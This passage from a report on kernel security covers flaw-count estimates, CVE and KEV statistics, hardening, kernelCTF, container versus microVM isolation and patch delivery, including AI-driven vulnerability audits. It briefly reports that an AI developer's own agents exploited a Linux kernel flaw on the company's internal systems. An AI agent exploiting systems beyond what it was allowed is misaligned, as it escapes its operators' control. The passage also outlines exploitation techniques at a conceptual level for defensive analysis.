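The first search found a share *n*₁/*N* of all flaws. If the second search is independent of it, about the same share of the second search's *n*₂ finds should be flaws that the first had already found, so *m*/*n*₂ ≈ *n*₁/*N*. Rearranging gives the formula *N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. Suppose two teams audit a driver and find 30 and 40 flaws, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 40 / 12 = 100. Together they have found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain.

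The formula assumes that both teams searched the same version of the code and can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. It also assumes that a flaw found in one search is no more likely than any other to be found in the second. This last assumption fails for real flaws because some are easier to find than others. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, people found 50, the tool found 60, and 46 of these were the same. The formula gives 50 × 60 / 46, or about 65, although there are 100. The estimate for a kernel would therefore probably be too low.

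Nobody can apply the formula to these audits yet, because the published accounts do not give an overlap between independent searches. The 299 flaws under public discussion do not provide one, because they may include OpenAI's own reports and there is no total for everyone else's finds. OpenAI's July and October runs do not provide one either, because the same company ran both and developers were fixing and adding flaws in between. Two AI companies could produce an estimate by auditing the same kernel version and comparing their lists. However, Torvalds has complained that people with the same tools keep reporting the same bugs, which suggests that the lists would overlap heavily and the estimate would again be too low.

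## Recorded vulnerabilities and how many are exploited

The CVE catalogue lists thousands of flaws that developers have fixed, but nobody knows how many remain. The yearly totals for Linux and for Microsoft's products have risen sharply in 2026. Each total depends on how many flaws the code contains, how hard people have searched for them, and which ones the developers choose to record.

### How a Linux fix gets a CVE number

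For most of the kernel's history, outsiders such as researchers and Linux distributors requested CVE numbers for its flaws. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) quotes Kroah-Hartman as saying in 2019 that CVEs "do not work at all" for Linux, because developers fix bugs and pass on the fixes so quickly. Others kept assigning numbers, often for reasons the developers considered bad. On February 13, 2024, the kernel project became a CVE Numbering Authority, which allowed it to take over issuing numbers for its own software.

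Ravi's fix for the webcam driver would now get its number as follows.

1. The fix reaches a stable release by the usual route. Linux Kernel Monkey Log's *Linux CVE assignment process*, a post on Kroah-Hartman's blog, explains that the kernel's security team does not mark or announce security fixes.
2. The CVE team, which has three or four senior developers, reviews every change in that stable release and votes on whether it should have a CVE.
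3. If so, they publish the number on a public mailing list, together with the identifier of the original fix.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable because of the kernel's position in the system, and this is often not evident when the bug is fixed. The team is therefore "overly cautious" and assigns a CVE number to any bug fix it identifies as potentially relevant to security. A missing length check would qualify, and so might a bug that only crashes a rarely used driver.

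The team doesn't normally assign a CVE number to a flaw before someone fixes it, though a reporter can ask for a reserved number. On November 18, 2026, for example, LWN carried a report from the security company Xint about a local privilege escalation flaw in SCTP, a network protocol. The flaw had been in the kernel since version 4.15 and had no patch yet, so under the normal rule it would not have a CVE number. The team also doesn't assign numbers to flaws that affect only versions the project no longer supports.

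A Linux CVE therefore stands for a fix, and some bugs need several fixes, each of which ideally gets its own number. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the team also sometimes overlooks a fix that should have one. The total may thus count some flaws more than once and miss others.

The number also doesn't show how serious the flaw is. The team has traditionally left users to judge severity, since the same bug may be harmless in a refrigerator and dangerous in a data centre. Of the 6,464 CVEs that Przymus and colleagues studied, only 58% had a severity score, and the scores had almost no relationship to how soon developers fixed the flaws. By June 2026 the kernel project was rating some CVEs itself, but NIST, the US standards agency, did not always agree with its ratings. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for kernel.org as of 06/15/2026* (2026) compares the project's ratings with the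 agency's own. For CVE-2026-22988, both rated the threat to the machine's availability as high, but the project also rated the threat to confidentiality and integrity as high, while NIST rated it as none.

### Why the Linux totals jumped

After the change in 2024, the project issued about ten times as many CVEs as outsiders had reported before. LWN quotes Kroah-Hartman as writing that the project went from issuing none to being the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025. The new rule would have raised the count even if the code had stayed the same, so comparing counts from before and after February 2024 cannot show whether Linux became less secure. The studies that put the average lifetime of a flaw at about five years used the older, more selective entries.

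Totals for a single year can also differ because the year in a CVE number need not be the year of publication. The Linux project published 4,451 CVEs in 2024, but by April 2025 only 3,067 valid entries had 2024 numbers, because the team had also reviewed earlier fixes and given them numbers from earlier years. Flaws fixed in 2026 may also have older numbers. Cybersecurity Help's *Debian update for linux* (2026) lists 305 flaws that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, fixed in one update that May. The first is CVE-2023-53228, in the driver for AMD's graphics chips.

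Monthly figures depend on when the team has time to record entries. Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, tried to separate new entries from backfilled ones. In *Linux kernel CVEs hit a record pace in May* (Spengler, 2026), he counted 177 kernel CVEs in March 2026, 378 in April, and 892 in May with a few days of the month left. Three earlier months had higher totals, up to 1,073 in May 2024, but those included backfilled entries.

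In July the project published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours. One participant on the oss-security mailing list called the policy "malicious compliance" and suggested that the batch might contain one security problem and hundreds of typo fixes. Kroah-Hartman explained that he had fallen behind during six weeks of conferences and holidays and had caught up over a weekend.

Most entries matter little to most users, though the complaint about typing errors was an exaggeration, since the policy applies to bug fixes. Kroah-Hartman advises administrators to compare the files each CVE affects with those built into their own kernel. He says this leaves about 10% of the total on a "normal" system. In the Debian update, Cybersecurity Help rated 86% of the flaws low, 12% medium and 1% high. These are one company's ratings of one update, and the company rated the update as a whole high, because a single serious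 flaw is enough to make it urgent.

### Linux and Microsoft in 2026

Counting by release avoids some of these problems. In August 2026 Kroah-Hartman posted a graph of CVEs fixed per Linux release, covering only releases made after the change of policy. Journalists read slightly different values from the graph, so the second column below gives those from Tom's Hardware and the third gives those from Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*.

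| Linux release | Tom's Hardware | Linux Pro Magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the later 6.x releases | about 500 | about 500, with a dip at 6.14 |
| 7.0 | over 1,000 | about 1,200 |
| 7.2 | over 1,500 | nearly 2,000 |

Tom's Hardware also wrote that Linux 7.3 could exceed 2,000, a projection made in August, when 7.3 was about to enter testing. The graph leaves out fixes in the long-term versions that many companies use because, as Kroah-Hartman explained, those versions branch off and do not form a single timeline.

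Microsoft's figures have risen even faster. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the company fixed just over 1,100 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 1,411 on October 13, 2026, alone. Krebs on Security (2026) reports another 1,093 on November 10, which brought the year's total to more than 5,100. The highest yearly total before 2026 was 1,261, in 2020.

These totals cover all of Microsoft's products, including Office, Outlook and the .NET programming tools, so they are of limited use for judging the Windows kernel. Of the November flaws, 535 let an attacker gain more privileges on a machine. That group includes local privilege escalations in the kernel, but also flaws in services and applications that run outside it. Comparing Microsoft's 5,100 with the Linux figures doesn't show which kernel is better, because the Linux project counts fixes in one kernel under a very broad rule, while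 Microsoft counts flaws in many products under its own criteria.

Both increases came mainly from AI-assisted searches, which began to find old flaws in large numbers. In October, Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft credits language models for the volume of bugs found.

### Flaws per million lines

A larger program has more room for flaws, so it seems natural to divide the count by the size of the code. For Linux 7.2, with 1,500 fixes and about 41 million lines, the calculation is

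1,500 / 41 ≈ 37 CVEs fixed per million lines per release.

The higher reading of the graph, nearly 2,000, gives a rate of about 49 fixes per million lines. At the lower rate, the phone kernel of four million lines would have about 150 relevant fixes per release. That is 10% of 1,500, which matches Kroah-Hartman's estimate for a normal system, although he was not speaking of phones in particular.

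This rate measures how quickly people fix flaws, not how many the code contains. If a million lines contain *N* flaws and developers find and fix a share *p* of them during one release cycle, the number of fixes is

*F* = *pN*

An *F* of 37 could mean 740 flaws per million lines, of which developers fixed 5%, or 185, of which they fixed 20%. The first kernel would have four times as many flaws as the second but the same CVE rate. In the 6.x period, 500 fixes in about 40 million lines made *F* about 12.5. If *N* was 740 throughout, *p* rose from 1.7% to 5%, and better searching alone would have tripled *F* from 12.5 to 37.

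There is some evidence that this is roughly what happened. Kroah-Hartman remarked that it was as if "some random tools got a bit better" in recent months. He said that the release that introduced the most CVEs is 5.15, from 2021. It added ksmbd, the file server in which Heelan found his flaws, and a new driver for Windows-formatted disks, which may explain part of its total. If a recent decline in the quality of new code had caused the rise, most of the flaws should come from recent releases. The evidence is not conclusive, because people have had less time to find the flaws in those releases.

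Two older studies dealt with the problem by searching each version in the same way. In 2001 Andy Chou and colleagues at Stanford University ran a fixed set of automatic checkers over successive versions of Linux, up to 2.4.1. The checkers looked for particular kinds of mistake, such as using a pointer without checking that it is valid. They found that drivers had up to seven times the error rate of the rest of the kernel. In 2011 Nicolas Palix and colleagues repeated the study on versions released between 2003 and 2010. Linux had more than doubled in size, but the number of faults per line had fallen, and drivers no longer had the highest rate.

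The same checkers examined every version, so a fall in the number of reports cannot be due to less searching. This makes the two studies better evidence of a trend than any CVE count. But the studies cover only the kinds of mistake that the checkers recognise, and developers who use similar checkers will remove those first. Such mistakes can therefore become rarer while a reversed permission check remains as likely as before. The studies' rates are also not directly comparable with the figure of 37, because Chou and Palix counted suspected faults present in a version, whether or not they affected security.

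OpenAI's audit found about 340 privilege escalations per million lines of the code it examined. That is nine times the CVE rate for Linux 7.2, which is 37 per million lines, even though CVEs include every kind of flaw that might matter. The audited code is especially exposed, but the difference is still far too large to treat the CVE rate as an estimate of the flaws that remain.

### How many flaws attackers are known to use

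CISA started the KEV catalogue in November 2021. Very few flaws meet its three conditions for being added, which are that the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and users can do something about it, such as installing an update.

In October 2026 Krebs on Security quoted Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra as saying that only 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities had appeared in the catalogue that year. For Linux, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* (2026) reported in late August that the catalogue contained more than two dozen kernel flaws in total. The Microsoft figure covers all the company's products over less than a year, whereas the Linux figure covers one kernel over nearly five years.

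| Software | Period | KEV entries | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 2026, to November 10 | 217 | about 95,000 |
| All Microsoft products | 2026, to October 13 | 26 | more than 4,000 |
| Linux kernel | November 2021 to August 2026 | more than two dozen | well over 6,464 |

Dividing the third column by the fourth gives about one in 440 for all suppliers, one in 150 for Microsoft, and less than one in 200 for Linux. These ratios show only the order of magnitude, because CISA may add a flaw to its list years after the flaw received its CVE number, so some of the 217 entries may not be among the 95,000 flaws.

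A flaw can also get a KEV entry without widespread criminal attacks. CISA added one Linux flaw after an AI developer's own agents exploited it on the company's internal systems, and SecurityWeek knew of no other reports of anyone exploiting it.

### Why attackers use so few of the known flaws

Many recorded flaws are useless to an attacker. Some are in drivers that the target machine never loads, and others cause a crash but don't give access to data. Kroah-Hartman's estimate that nine out of ten CVEs don't concern a normal system accounts for much of the gap between recorded and exploited flaws. Hardening makes some of the remaining flaws harder to exploit.

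Usefulness cannot explain the whole gap, however, because the kernel evidently had many more exploitable flaws than attackers were seen to exploit. Even if maintainers eventually reject half of the 948 exploitable flaws that OpenAI reported, hundreds remain, while attackers are known to have used a few dozen kernel flaws in almost five years.

Attackers may not have needed the unexploited vulnerabilities. Suppose someone tricks Ana into running a malicious program. The program runs with Ana's permissions, so it can read all of her files immediately. The attacker needs a kernel flaw only to reach other users' files, take over the machine or hide from security software, and one such flaw is enough.

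The number of exploited flaws therefore depends heavily on demand. Suppose 20 criminal groups each need one way to become root on Linux, and an exploit stays useful for six months before too many machines have the fix. The groups will use at most 40 flaws a year, and fewer if they share or sell exploits. That limit is the same whether the kernel contains 100 suitable flaws or 10,000, so KEV would look much the same for a good kernel and a bad one as long as both had enough flaws to meet the demand.

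Attackers can also choose other targets. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, which sells patch-management software, told Krebs on Security that 44% of the vulnerabilities exploited in 2026 were in edge devices and tools for IT management or remote access. Edge devices, such as firewalls, sit between a company's network and the Internet. An attacker who takes over an edge device or one of these tools may already have privileged access to the network and not need a kernel flaw. Another four in ten were in a group that includes kernels, the rest of the operating system, browsers, server software and programs on users' own machines.

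Some attacks on kernels also go unnoticed, and KEV can list a vulnerability only if someone has found evidence that it was exploited. Kernel attacks are especially hard to detect because a successful attacker controls the system that records activity on the machine, and can delete logs or disable security software. A spy who uses an exploit against five chosen people leaves less evidence than a criminal who uses it against 50,000 companies. Many home routers and other small devices that run Linux have nobody monitoring them.

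In his slides on the kernel security process, Kroah-Hartman gives the mean time to exploit as 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, five in 2024 and minus seven in 2026. He names no source and does not say when the count starts. If it starts when a flaw is published, the 2026 figure means that attackers began exploiting flaws an average of a week before publication. The average includes only flaws that attackers were eventually caught using. It therefore suggests that zero-days are a growing share of known attacks, but it does not show how many attacks there are or how many have gone unnoticed.

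The small number of KEV entries is therefore fairly good evidence that any particular kernel flaw is unlikely to harm an ordinary user, but weak evidence that a kernel would withstand a targeted attack by someone willing to pay for a way in. The KEV record may also become less useful for predicting future attacks, because most of it dates from a time when a kernel exploit required rare skills. OpenAI's October search cost about $1,280 per working exploit, so groups that once made do with stolen passwords may now be able to afford kernel exploits. Kroah-Hartman wrote in July that dealing with the flaws language models are finding would take at least 18 months, and that people would have to keep updating their systems throughout that time if they expected to be secure.

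## Hardening and the barriers placed around the kernel

Developers can make kernel flaws harder to exploit even before anyone has found them. Some defences obstruct one step of an attack. Others reduce the amount of kernel code an attacker can reach, or add a second barrier in case the kernel fails.

### Obstructing an attack

Suppose an attacker with an ordinary account on Ana's machine wants to exploit the missing length check in the webcam driver. The overflow overwrites whatever lies after a 64-byte block of kernel memory. To become root, the attacker has to get something worth overwriting into that place and find out where other things are in memory. They then have to either make the kernel run code of their choice or change its record of which user they are.

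The kernel's memory allocator normally puts blocks of similar size side by side, so an attacker can make requests that place a valuable record right after the webcam block. The RANDOM_KMALLOC_CACHES option makes the kernel keep 16 separate areas for each size and assign each place in the code that requests memory to one of them. The assignment changes at every boot, and the two blocks share an area only about one time in 16. Marco Elver's patch *slab* instead sorts blocks by data type, so the separation depends less on luck. Attackers can respond with a cross-cache attack, in which they get the kernel to empty part of one area and reuse that memory for another.

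Address randomisation loads the kernel at a different address each time the machine starts, which makes its contents harder for an attacker to find. An ordinary PC has about 500 possible positions, and a wrong guess usually causes a crash. But the kernel's code moves as one block, so an attacker who learns the address of one function can work out where the rest is. If the function is known to lie 5,000 bytes from the start of the kernel, subtracting 5,000 from its address gives the kernel's starting address. Anthropic reports that the AI model Mythos Preview got past this defence without human help when it wrote privilege-escalation exploits for Linux.

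Attackers used to put their own code in an ordinary program's memory, called user memory, and make the kernel run it. Processors now have two protections against this, which Intel calls SMEP and SMAP. SMEP prevents the processor from running code in user memory while it is in kernel mode. SMAP also prevents it from reading or writing user memory in that mode, except when the kernel briefly lifts the restriction, for example to copy a file's contents into Ana's editor.

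An attacker can still misuse instructions that are already in the kernel, by overwriting a stored function address so that the kernel jumps to the wrong place. Control-flow integrity limits this by adding a check before the kernel calls a function through a stored address. The check compares the function's type with the type the caller expects, and the kernel halts if they differ. The attacker may still find a useful function of the right type, which would pass the check. Jumps back to the caller can be checked against a protected copy of the return addresses.

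An attack that changes only data bypasses both the processor rules and control-flow integrity. For example, an attacker can set their user ID to zero (root) without making the kernel run their own code or redirecting a jump.

The argument for these defences is that many exploits share techniques, so one change can disrupt exploits for flaws that nobody has found yet. In an early report on its contest for Linux exploits, Google (2022) wrote that every submission had used the kernel's message queues to obtain secret information from kernel memory. But attackers can invent new techniques. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI examined a sample of 166 exploits from its October audit and found 10 techniques that were new to both the company and outside experts.

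### Leaving less code to attack

An attacker cannot exploit a flaw in code they cannot reach. Linux offers about 450 system calls on an ordinary PC, and a typical service in a container uses fewer than 50, according to HackerNoon's *Kubernetes Security Starts With the Syscall*. Seccomp lets a program, or the software that starts it, give the kernel a list of permitted calls. The kernel then rejects any other call before running the code behind it.

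A filter of this kind works against flaws of any type, including the logic errors that KASAN cannot detect. In 2022 someone found that the kernel's code for grouping processes lacked a permission check. This flaw could let a program in a container run commands as root on the host, the machine that runs the containers. The default filter in Docker, a popular container system, blocked the attack.

However, a filter cannot block calls that a program needs. ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw* describes GhostLock, a flaw that researchers at Nebula Security found in 2026. Their exploit makes only the ordinary calls that programs use to coordinate parallel tasks. They say it works 97% of the time and can escape from a container.

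Administrators can also leave out or block kernel modules, the parts of Linux that load only when needed. AWS's *"Fragnesia" Local Privilege Escalation report* (2026) explains that Fragnesia, another 2026 flaw, did not affect Amazon's version of Linux because it does not include the module that the published exploit used. For a related flaw, AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* advised some customers to block the loading of further modules until the next restart. It also suggested turning off user namespaces, which let an ordinary user act as root within a private view of the system and so expose kernel code that otherwise only administrators can reach.

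Kernel developers have also deleted old code. According to it-daily, in 2026 they removed drivers for SGI and IBM hardware, along with the FreeVxFS file system, whose maintainer said it now served mainly as practice material for bug-finding tools. These deletions are small compared with the kernel's growth. The same article reports about 560,000 new lines between Linux 7.2 and 7.3, twenty times the 28,000 lines of networking code that Lunn proposed to delete in April.

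New features can also expose old code. SMC-D, a communication method for IBM mainframes, could not run on ordinary PCs, and few people had examined it. Developers then reorganised it and added a virtual device that made it available on PCs. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that the security company XBOW found a flaw there that let a user with network-administration rights become root.

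### Rust in the Linux kernel

Nearly all of the Linux kernel is in C, which requires the programmer to ensure that every memory access is valid. Since the end of 2022 developers have also been able to use Rust, whose compiler does much of this work. The compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data and rejects code that could use the data after it has been freed or let two processors change it at once without coordination. Where it cannot know the length of a piece of data in advance, it inserts a check that runs with the program.

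If Ravi's webcam driver were written in Rust, it would not overwrite the neighbouring memory. If its author forgot to handle an overlong request, the inserted check would stop the kernel, so an attacker could crash the machine but not take it over.

These guarantees do not extend to code that programmers mark as "unsafe", which they need to operate hardware and call the kernel's C functions. The first CVE for Rust code in the kernel, in December 2025, concerned unsafe code in the driver that passes messages between Android apps. Two processors could change the same list at the same time, which could crash the machine. Like KASAN, the Rust compiler would miss a reversed permission check.

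Linux kernel developers stopped calling Rust support experimental at the end of 2025, but Rust still makes up only a small share of the code, probably less than 1%. Most of it is in new drivers, so for now it prevents new flaws but does little about those already in the C code.

### A layer beneath the Windows kernel

Windows has an arrangement called virtualization-based security that protects some functions even after an attacker has taken over the ordinary kernel. It uses a hypervisor, the kind of program that normally runs several virtual machines on one computer. Its memory-integrity feature works like this:

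1. When the computer starts, Microsoft's hypervisor loads before the ordinary kernel and has more control over the hardware.
2. The hypervisor creates two levels of trust. The ordinary kernel, its drivers and all normal programs run in the lower level, and a small Secure Kernel runs in the upper one.
3. The hypervisor keeps its own table of memory permissions. The processor checks this table in addition to the ordinary kernel's table, and the ordinary kernel cannot change it.
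4. When Windows loads a driver, code in the upper level checks its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the hypervisor allows the processor to run the driver's code in kernel mode and forbids any changes to that code.
5. Suppose an attacker then exploits the driver and can write anywhere in the ordinary kernel's memory. They can write new machine code there and mark it as executable in the kernel's own table, but the processor still refuses to run it because the hypervisor's table forbids it.

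The rule that only approved code may run in kernel mode now depends on the hypervisor, the Secure Kernel and the hardware and firmware beneath them. This is much less code than the ordinary kernel and its drivers. The upper level can also hold secrets, such as the credentials a user needs to log in to other machines on a company network.

The rule that Ana's files are private still depends on the ordinary kernel, because an attacker can change a user number there without adding any code. An attacker may also load an old driver that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Microsoft tries to prevent this with a list of blocked drivers. Virtualization-based security therefore reduces the trusted computing base for some policies, but the ordinary kernel must still be trusted for the rest.

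### kernelCTF

Google pays outsiders to break hardened Linux kernels, which shows how well the defences work against people with a reason to defeat them. It has run such contests since 2020. Packet Storm's *Google wants to make Linux kernel flaws harder to exploit* reported in 2022 that every successful entry up to then had escaped from a container through a kernel flaw.

In the current contest, kernelCTF, participants log in to a server as an ordinary user and try to read a secret text, the "flag", that only a successful attack can reveal. The flag is a very good test oracle. A participant with a zero-day has to report the flaw to the kernel's security team within seven days, and Google pays only after the participant has published the exploit with an explanation. The rules from the time when Linux 6.1 was the newest long-term version describe three targets:

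- The **long-term target** runs the newest long-term version of Linux without io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data. The rules also announced that it would run without nftables, part of the packet filter.
- The **mitigation target** runs an older kernel with experimental defences. Participants may use flaws that are already public, but the exploit must clearly bypass one of the defences.
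- The **cloud target** runs the kernel of Google's own cloud service for containers, with io_uring and nftables switched on.

The mitigation target is the best-designed part of the experiment because it has known flaws that participants can use. A lack of successful attacks would therefore be evidence that the defences work, not just that nobody had found a flaw. SC Media's *Google ups Linux kernel vulnerability bounties* lists cross-cache attacks among the techniques these defences are meant to stop. Exploits must succeed in at least 70% of runs, so an exploit that relied on the one-in-16 chance of sharing a memory area would not qualify.

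Google's rewards for kernel exploits show which obstacles it considers valuable. The base reward on the long-term target was $21,337. Google added $10,000 if the exploit worked in 90% of runs, $20,000 if it did not need user namespaces, and $20,000 if it used a zero-day, for a maximum of $71,337. If the organisers had to supply the kernel's randomised address, the exploit lost only the reliability bonus.

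By early November 2026, kernelCTF had accepted 26 zero-day privilege escalations that year, about one every 12 days. Skilled attackers can therefore regularly defeat a kernel with more protection than most machines have. The number is a poor measure of how many flaws exist, because the older rules accepted only the first exploit for each version of the long-term target, and Google replaced the version every two to four weeks. If that limit still applied, this target could have had only about 11 to 22 winners in the period. Google also cannot know how many people tried and gave up, so the success rate is unknown.

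OpenAI tested its auditing system on an adapted kernelCTF target and on the ordinary desktop system where it found 948 flaws.

| OpenAI's tests in 2026 | Ordinary desktop system | Adapted kernelCTF target |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalations | 948 distinct flaws | 21 exploits |
| API cost | $1,213,430 | $32,936 |
| Cost per result | $1,280 | $1,568 |
| Duration | 10 days, including manual analysis | 112 hours |

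OpenAI spent 37 times as much on the desktop run, so it would probably have found many more flaws there even if both systems had been equally hard to attack. The first row therefore doesn't show that hardening stopped 98% of the attacks. The difference of only 23% in cost per result doesn't show that hardening hardly matters either, because searchers tend to find the easiest flaws first. With 37 times the budget, the agents might soon have run out of flaws in the smaller amount of reachable code, and each further exploit would have cost more. The 948 are also distinct flaws, while several of the 21 exploits might use the same one.

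A fairer test would run the exploits for the 948 flaws on a hardened build of the same kernel and count how many still worked. Testers could switch on one defence at a time to see which stopped the exploits. A failed exploit might work after some changes, so the agents would also need time to adapt it.

OpenAI estimated that its 21 exploits would have earned about $1.5 million if kernelCTF had accepted them. That is almost exactly 21 times the maximum reward of $71,337, so the estimate seems to assume that every exploit would have received every bonus. Because kernelCTF allows only one winner per version, collecting 21 rewards on the long-term target would also have taken 42 to 84 weeks. The estimate is better evidence of how cheap exploits have become than of what OpenAI could have earned. According to Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026),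 OpenAI expects better tools to reduce the cost further.

### Barriers between customers

A cloud company runs programs for customers who may be hostile to one another. The cheapest way to separate them is to put each customer's programs in a container. The kernel gives a container its own view of files, processes and the network, and limits how much memory and processor time it can use. But all containers on a machine make system calls to the same kernel, so a single kernel flaw may let one customer break into another's container.

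gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary user program written mostly in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. It answers the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker normally has to take over gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host kernel that those few calls can reach. In return, programs that make many system calls run more slowly.

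Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives each customer's program a small virtual machine, or microVM, with its own Linux kernel. An attacker who becomes root there controls only that microVM. To get out, they need a flaw in Firecracker, in the host kernel's virtualization code (KVM), or in another part of the host that handles the microVM's data. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust when AWS engineers described it in 2020.

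| Separation between customers | What it adds to the trusted base | Is the host kernel still trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | Software that starts and manages containers | Yes, through most of its system calls |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel | Yes, through fewer calls |
| Firecracker | Firecracker, KVM and the processor's virtualization functions | Yes, for KVM, networking and storage |
| Separate machines | The network between them and the system that manages them | No shared kernel |

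gVisor and Firecracker thus add code to the trusted base and leave the host kernel in it. They are useful because they give an attacker fewer ways to reach that kernel. Only separate machines remove the shared kernel altogether. They also prevent leaks through a shared processor, but they leave expensive hardware idle whenever a customer has little work for it.

Two tests from 2026 show both the strength and the limits of a microVM. ShivamNayak11 reported in *Dirty Frag* that exploits for two new Linux flaws failed to escape a Firecracker microVM on a deliberately unpatched system. The result is plausible because the exploits changed data held by the microVM's own kernel, which is separate from the host's. However, the tester's company sells protected environments built on Firecracker, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

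In the other test, Paulos Yibelo of the company pwn.ai gained root access to the host from inside a microVM, using a flaw he had found in the host kernel's networking code and named PwnEscape, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. The flaw had been in Linux since 2008 and was not in Firecracker or KVM. Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without its "jailer", a program that restricts what Firecracker may do, so his full takeover was not of a recommended installation. AWS said that its services were not affected. But Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that Yibelo also read fragments of host memory from sandboxes that the cloud company Vercel was using in production.

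KVM has also had flaws, including one called Januscape that went unfixed for 16 years. SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems* reports that it could let an attacker out of a virtual machine. Google runs a separate contest for KVM and offers $250,000 for a full escape, according to Dark Reading's *Google opens 250k bug bounty contest for VM hypervisor*. This is 3.5 times the old maximum for the long-term kernelCTF target, which suggests that Google expects escapes from virtual machines to be rarer or more damaging. At least one researcher has already collected the full amount.

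### Are containers a security boundary?

In 2026 the security company Depthfirst announced that containers "are no longer a security boundary". According to Cybernews, the company argued that, because of AI, the industry could no longer rely on the Linux kernel as a strong boundary, as it long had, and cited 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since January. It advised administrators to move untrusted programs to microVMs.

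Depthfirst sells AI-based security tools and benefits when customers worry about such flaws. Its total is also weak evidence, because most Linux CVEs do not affect a normal system. Exploits that have escaped from containers, such as GhostLock, support the claim better.

The words "no longer" are misleading, though. Grattafiori (2016), in *Understanding and Hardening Linux Containers*, described the security of this kind of separation as "questionable". Microsoft recommends Hyper-V isolation for hostile customers. Avrahami (2020), in *Escaping Virtualized Containers*, described cloud providers that separated customers' containers with Kata, another system based on small virtual machines. In November 2025, before the wave of AI-found flaws, AWS said in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) that it does not consider containers a security boundary and does not use them to isolate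 customers from each other. That bulletin concerned three flaws in runc, a program that starts containers, so the weakness was in the container software and not in the kernel.

A well-configured container also stops some attacks, and it may be enough for separating programs that belong to the same company. When Google released gVisor, jessfraz objected in *Containers, Security, and Echo Chambers* that its publicity ignored the protection containers already had by default, including seccomp filters. Docker's filter blocked the 2022 flaw, which supports this objection.

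The cloud providers' choices are better evidence than the vendors' warnings, because the providers pay for the extra barriers themselves. These companies do not rely on the kernel's system-call interface alone to separate hostile customers, though they may expect it to fail only rarely. If a breach between customers would cost a provider $1 billion, microVMs that cost an extra $1 million a year are worth buying when they reduce the yearly chance of a breach by more than 0.1 percentage points.

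Phone makers face a different risk from cloud providers. An Android phone runs apps from many companies that have no reason to trust one another, and separates them mainly with a single Linux kernel, supported by seccomp filters and further access rules. An attacker who breaks that barrier on one phone gets one person's data, while one who escapes from a container on a cloud server may reach the data of every customer on that machine.

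## How fixes reach machines

Even with hardening, a flaw stays on a machine until developers fix the code and the machine's owner installs the update. Several independent groups pass along a Linux fix, whereas Microsoft handles nearly every step before installation for a Windows fix.

### The route on Linux

Suppose a researcher finds the missing length check in the webcam driver and realises that an attacker could use it to become root.

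1. The researcher writes privately to the driver's maintainers, and copies in the kernel's security team if there are only one or two of them. The Linux kernel documentation requires a reproducer with every such report, because developers need one to judge whether a fix works.
2. The maintainers prepare a fix and get it into Torvalds's copy of the source, the mainline. At the reporter's request they may hold it back for up to 7 days, or exceptionally 14, so that others can test it and plan a large rollout. The security team's role ends once the fix is in the mainline, as Kroah-Hartman confirmed in May 2026.
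3. The stable maintainers copy the fix into older versions, which usually get a new release every week or two.
4. Distributions such as Ubuntu and Debian, which package Linux for users, add the fix to their own kernels. If their version is old, they may have to rewrite the fix to suit it, which developers call backporting.
5. The machine's owner installs the new kernel and restarts. Some distributions also offer live patches, which load a corrected copy of the faulty function and redirect calls to it while the kernel keeps running.

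The fourth step varies most. *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 kernel branches from eight distributions. Fedora and Arch move to a new main version every two or three months and get its fixes automatically. Most of the others keep one version for years and copy fixes into it, in groups or one at a time. No approach was best in every respect, since distributions that took in changes quickly also took in more new bugs, while the cautious ones missed fixes or applied them late.

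### The route on Windows

Microsoft's security staff reproduce a reported flaw and judge its severity. Developers then write and test a fix for each supported version. The company publishes most fixes on Patch Tuesday, the second Tuesday of the month. According to *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023), Adobe and many other companies have adopted the same date. If a problem cannot wait, Microsoft publishes an "out-of-band" update, as it did after Patch Tuesday in September 2026.

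Home PCs normally install updates automatically. Companies often use a staged rollout, in which a small group of machines gets the update first and the rest follow if nothing breaks. If an update crashes one machine in 1,000, a first group of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one crash. Windows updates are cumulative, so a company that postpones one because of one troublesome change also postpones all the security fixes in it.

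Windows fixes stay secret for longer than Linux fixes because the source is closed. But once an update is out, attackers can compare the old and new program files to find what changed. As with Linux, users are then at risk until they install the fix.

### Why a kernel repair can be checked

The repair to the webcam driver might be two lines that reject any request longer than 64 bytes instead of copying it. A reviewer can read those lines and the function around them, and see that shorter requests work as before. A tester can run the reproducer, which writes 65 bytes. On the old kernel KASAN reports an overflow, and on the new one the call only returns an error. Once a distribution has built and signed the new kernel, every customer with that version receives the same file, so nobody has to develop the repair again for each machine.

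This works because the fault has a location in the code, which a fault in a neural network usually lacks. It gives people a reason to rely on a kernel they know to be flawed, since one person's discovery can lead to a repair for everyone. But that reason is only as good as the speed of delivery. If fixes for exploitable flaws become public at a rate of *λ* per month and take *T* months on average to reach a device, the number of publicly documented flaws still open on it is, on average,

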